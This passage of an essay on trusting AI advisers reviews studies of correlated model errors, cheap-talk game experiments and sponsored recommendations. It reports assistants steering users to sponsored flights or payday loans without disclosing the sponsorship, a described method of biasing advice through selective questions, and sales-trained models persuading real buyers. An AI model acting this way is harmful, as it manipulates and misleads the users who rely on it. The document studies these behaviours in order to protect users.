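The measure Kierans and colleagues propose wouldn't help a user find her direction of agreement with an adviser. For two agents, it averages the probability of conflict across problem areas, weighted by how much the agents care about each. An assistant that completely opposes its user on one of four equally important areas scores 1/4, regardless of which area that is or what the assistant wants there. Kierans and colleagues tried the measure in simulations and case studies but did not apply it to real models.

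Even a single leaning is easy to mismeasure. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, sponsored recommendations appeared in only 4.7% of trials, whereas the original study implied about 65% for a comparable model. Another language model, used to grade the replies, was running out of space before it gave a verdict. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that their planned software had treated a precise seven-part answer from GPT-5.5 as if it distinguished only two cases.

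Companies' routine tests don't settle the matter either. *TourMart* points out that an ordinary A/B test, which compares bookings under two versions of a travel assistant, gives the same result whether the assistant found a better match or steered the traveler towards a higher commission. (*TourMart* (2026) proposes an audit method for this reason.)

A model's behavior may also change with the context. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play repeated two-player games under six descriptions, such as a business deal or a team task. Without messages, the models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When they could exchange a sentence before each round, the figure fell to 18.9%, but the effect varied greatly with the model and the description. The results suggest that a leaning measured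 in one setting may not carry over to another, though they cover only actions and don't show that the models' values were unstable.

### Shared errors and shared values

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, so it seems safe to infer that copies of a single model should not count as independent advisers.

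In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their forecasts has (1 + 2r)/3 of the error variance of a single forecast. That is 85% at a correlation of 0.77 and 47% at 0.2.

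Taking a majority vote among models can be less accurate than using the best single model. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user has no simple way of telling which one.

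Collina and colleagues already assume that all the models observe the same facts, so shared ignorance doesn't break their theorem, but the user learns only what the models know. Shared errors are a bigger problem for rules that compare two reports. Agreement is evidence of the truth if two advisers always disagree when one of them lies, but advisers who make the same mistakes can agree on something false without the user noticing.

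*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a way to measure this for any two models. The method samples answers repeatedly from both, pairs them, discards the pairs in which both are right, and counts how often the two models give the same wrong answer in the rest. A user could choose two advisers with a low score, though the score does not measure their motives.

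The experiments by Collina and colleagues give more direct evidence about values than errors about facts do. Collina and colleagues show that if each model's values were the user's own plus independent noise, a simple average of enough models would satisfy the hull condition. For ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 1,660 models to guarantee an ε of 0.05 with 95% confidence. In the MovieLens test, however, the simple average of 100 personas was worse than the best single persona. Independent noise would mostly have cancelled out in an average that large, so the personas probably shared a leaning. An average with unequal weights did much better, but the personas were variants of one set of instructions, and models from competing companies may differ more.

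### Advice with a sponsor

The flight experiment gives a model a clear conflict of interest. The operator tells the model that it is a travel assistant for a website with three sponsoring airlines. The user wants to fly to Mumbai, and there are two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored one costs $1,200 to $1,500, and the other costs $500 to $700.

Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials with each of twelve models. The share of trials in which a model picked the sponsored flight ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. In another test, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book it. GPT-4o brought up the sponsored alternative in 79% of trials, and in 71% of those it failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly. When a user in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, the ten open-weight models promoted a payday loan in 958 of 1,000 trials,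 and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in all 200.

In this experiment, the conflict comes from the operator's instructions. This suggests that a user can't infer an assistant's bias from the model's name alone, because another operator using the same model may have different sponsors. It also suggests that two assistants built on different models may have the same bias if the same company sponsors both. The experiment didn't test either implication.

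### What models say in a cheap-talk game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as advisers in the Crawford–Sobel game with one issue. Each model saw a state between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and then sent one message. The table compares how much the messages revealed with the most informative equilibrium, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. (It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which often gave unusable replies.)

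| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information revealed in equilibrium | Information revealed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models usually gave the true number plus their bias, so a user who knew the bias could subtract it to get the true number. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

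Even a user who believed these messages completely would do better than in equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, her expected loss would be about 0.014, the square of the bias, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium, which has two intervals.

If models behaved the same way on several issues, they would report θ + b. A user could estimate b from some test cases and subtract it on every issue, without looking for a direction of agreement. This is an extrapolation, since the benchmark covers only one issue and gives the model the exact value of its bias.

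### Are trained models equilibrium players?

These results make a strong case against applying the equilibrium theorems to current models. The models in the cheap-talk benchmark revealed information that a strategic adviser would have withheld. Some of the small models in Lorè and colleagues' experiment failed at much easier problems. In the game Harmony, one action is better for a player whatever the other player does. Yet in 591 of 600 games without messages, two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B both alternated between the better action and the worse one throughout the game.

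Newer models can also fail together at something each can do alone. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in a game about dividing resources. Every model could find the best joint plan when it had all the information. When the players' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk averaged 63.2% of the best joint score, compared with 18.0% for pairs that couldn't, even though nothing they said was binding. Pairs that could talk still reached the best plan in only a third of those rounds.

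But models may come to act more strategically, and some already can. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries of all seven intervals in 80% of its messages. The other models almost never named a correct interval. The researchers conclude that the reasoning models have this ability but use it only when asked.

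Training could lead a model to advise strategically even if it never reasons about equilibrium, because a company that rewards its model for sales will keep whatever behavior sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to win over simulated customers also became better at getting real people to buy. In the theory of Collina and colleagues, the strategic players can be the companies, which choose how to train their models and can adjust them when a rival does better.

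Equilibrium theory describes present models poorly, but it may still predict where commercial pressure will push them. Users who rely on the models' current openness should keep testing it, because the models' incentives do not preserve it.

### Comparisons, second opinions and topics

The best evidence for asking comparative questions comes from the sponsored-flight experiment. Maier and colleagues had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words). Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% with the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero with the two OpenAI models.

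The theory of comparative cheap talk doesn't explain this result, because a sponsored assistant favors some options over others. An adviser who cared only about the commission would have filled the table with false prices. The request probably worked because the models reported facts accurately when the user asked for them, so it could stop working if a company trained its model to sell. The flight experiment didn't test a more cautious use of the theory, which would be to ask the assistant to rank options in which it has the same stake, such as the flights that nobody sponsors.

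The case for consulting advisers with different biases is mostly theoretical. It depends on how the biases differ, which a user can't tell from the number of models or companies consulted. Two assistants that both gain from a sale may share the bias that matters most, so a user who wants to know whether to buy at all should look for an adviser with no stake in the sale. When conflict was strong in the resource game, pairs of different models did at least as well as either model did with its own copy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8% of the best joint score, while GPT-5 mini reached 68.2% with its copy and Claude reached 63.7% with its own. But those models were bargaining with each other, not advising a user.

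An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing what to discuss, as the agenda results for advisers with different priorities suggest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a shopping assistant could do this without making a false statement. Suppose a sponsored phone scores 9 for its battery and 3 for its camera, and a rival scores 5 and 9. A buyer who gives the battery a weight of 0.3 and the camera 0.7 values the sponsored phone at 4.8 and the rival at 7.8. If the assistant asks only how much she cares about battery life, she can answer truthfully and still get a recommendation for the sponsored phone. The part of the system that makes the recommendation needs no information about the sponsor.

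The paper shows this in a synthetic test and makes no claim about how often it happens to real shoppers. As a precaution, the user could sensibly list what matters to her before the assistant asks anything, and then ask which important attributes the conversation has left out. This advice is still an inference.
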